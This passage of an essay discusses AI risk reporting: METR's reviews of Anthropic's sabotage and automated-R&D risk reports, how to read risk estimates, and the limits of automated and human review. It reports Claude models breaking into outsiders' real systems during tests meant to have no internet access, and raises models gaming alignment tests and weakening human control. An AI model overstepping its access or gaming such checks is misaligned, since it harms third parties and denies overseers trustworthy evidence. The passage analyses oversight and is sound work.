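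Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and much less to safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

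An approver who saw only the word "low" would miss the most useful information, which is why the risk is low. If a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to do much damage, the rating will stop holding as models improve, and at the current pace that could be within months. A report should therefore state which claim its rating most depends on and what would overturn that claim.

A record of safe use is weak evidence that a model won't cause a rare disaster. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) agreed that the risk from an earlier model was "very low", partly because the public had used it for weeks without a major incident. Six weeks without a disaster rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, only disasters that happen more often than about once a fortnight. Such a record is better evidence about everyday misbehaviour, which is common enough to show up in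 that time.

In November, METR looked at a different danger, that AI systems might speed up AI research too much for people to keep control. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low in July but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Readers can't easily settle this disagreement about whether a threshold set in advance had been crossed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

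### Three objections

**A precise risk estimate can look better supported than it is.** Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to do well on those tests. A probability of 1 in 10,000 based on such evidence may be little better than a guess.

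This is a good reason to distrust any estimate close to a limit, but it matters less when the gap is wide. The hypothetical system above was 10,000 times over the proportional line, so the decision would be the same even if its estimated risk were 1,000 times too high. Approvers could ask for the lowest and highest probabilities that informed people defend, and check whether the decision changes between them. If it does, the estimate doesn't settle the decision, and they should record that.

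**Whoever sets a threshold may share the bias, and can move the threshold later.** Writing down a number doesn't make a person sensitive to scale. But that person has advantages over an approver on launch day, such as more time, no product waiting, and the chance to compare several sizes of harm at once. As the numb line showed, even a flawed limit can rule out the worst cases.

Changing the limit later is the more serious problem. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces a critic's complaint that Anthropic's revised safety policy abandoned its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the change as necessary flexibility. He may be right, since an early limit can be badly drawn, but a company is most likely to want flexibility when a valuable model reaches the limit.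 Requiring outside agreement before a company loosens a limit, or a delay before the change takes effect, would reduce this temptation. Both designs are inferred from the evidence, and both would also slow down sensible corrections.

**Automated reviewers miss things too.** Several of the designs above hand work to software because people get tired. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into outsiders' real systems during security tests that were supposed to have no internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company first looked for such cases by using an AI agent to find the relevant records, and scanned about 141,000 of them. The agent had overlooked a set of records that contained a fourth incident. Staff came across that set in August while preparing material for METR.

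Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. A simple scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to read, and Claude's review found the same four incidents and nothing else as bad. This is reassuring, but less so than the number of records suggests. A search that catches only half of all incidents would still find all four known ones about 6 per cent of the time. The four also came from tests built by the same partner, so they may resemble one another more than they resemble any incidents the search missed.

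Safeguards can also fail unnoticed for a long time. Anthropic's August risk report revealed an eleven-month gap in one of the company's automatic filters. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company hadn't noticed the gap earlier, and it affected the company's rating for chemical and biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues raise the broader worry that as developers use AI to supervise AI, the people in charge may struggle to verify the supervision.

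People can still check a random sample of the cases the software passes. By the rule of three, they would have to review about 3,000 and find no harm to rule out, with 95% confidence, a harm rate above 1 in 1,000. If one person can carefully review 25 cases a day, that is 120 working days, or four weeks for a team of six. A large company could afford this, but it only works if the reviewers are still paying attention at the end, so some of the cases they review should be harmful ones planted to test them.
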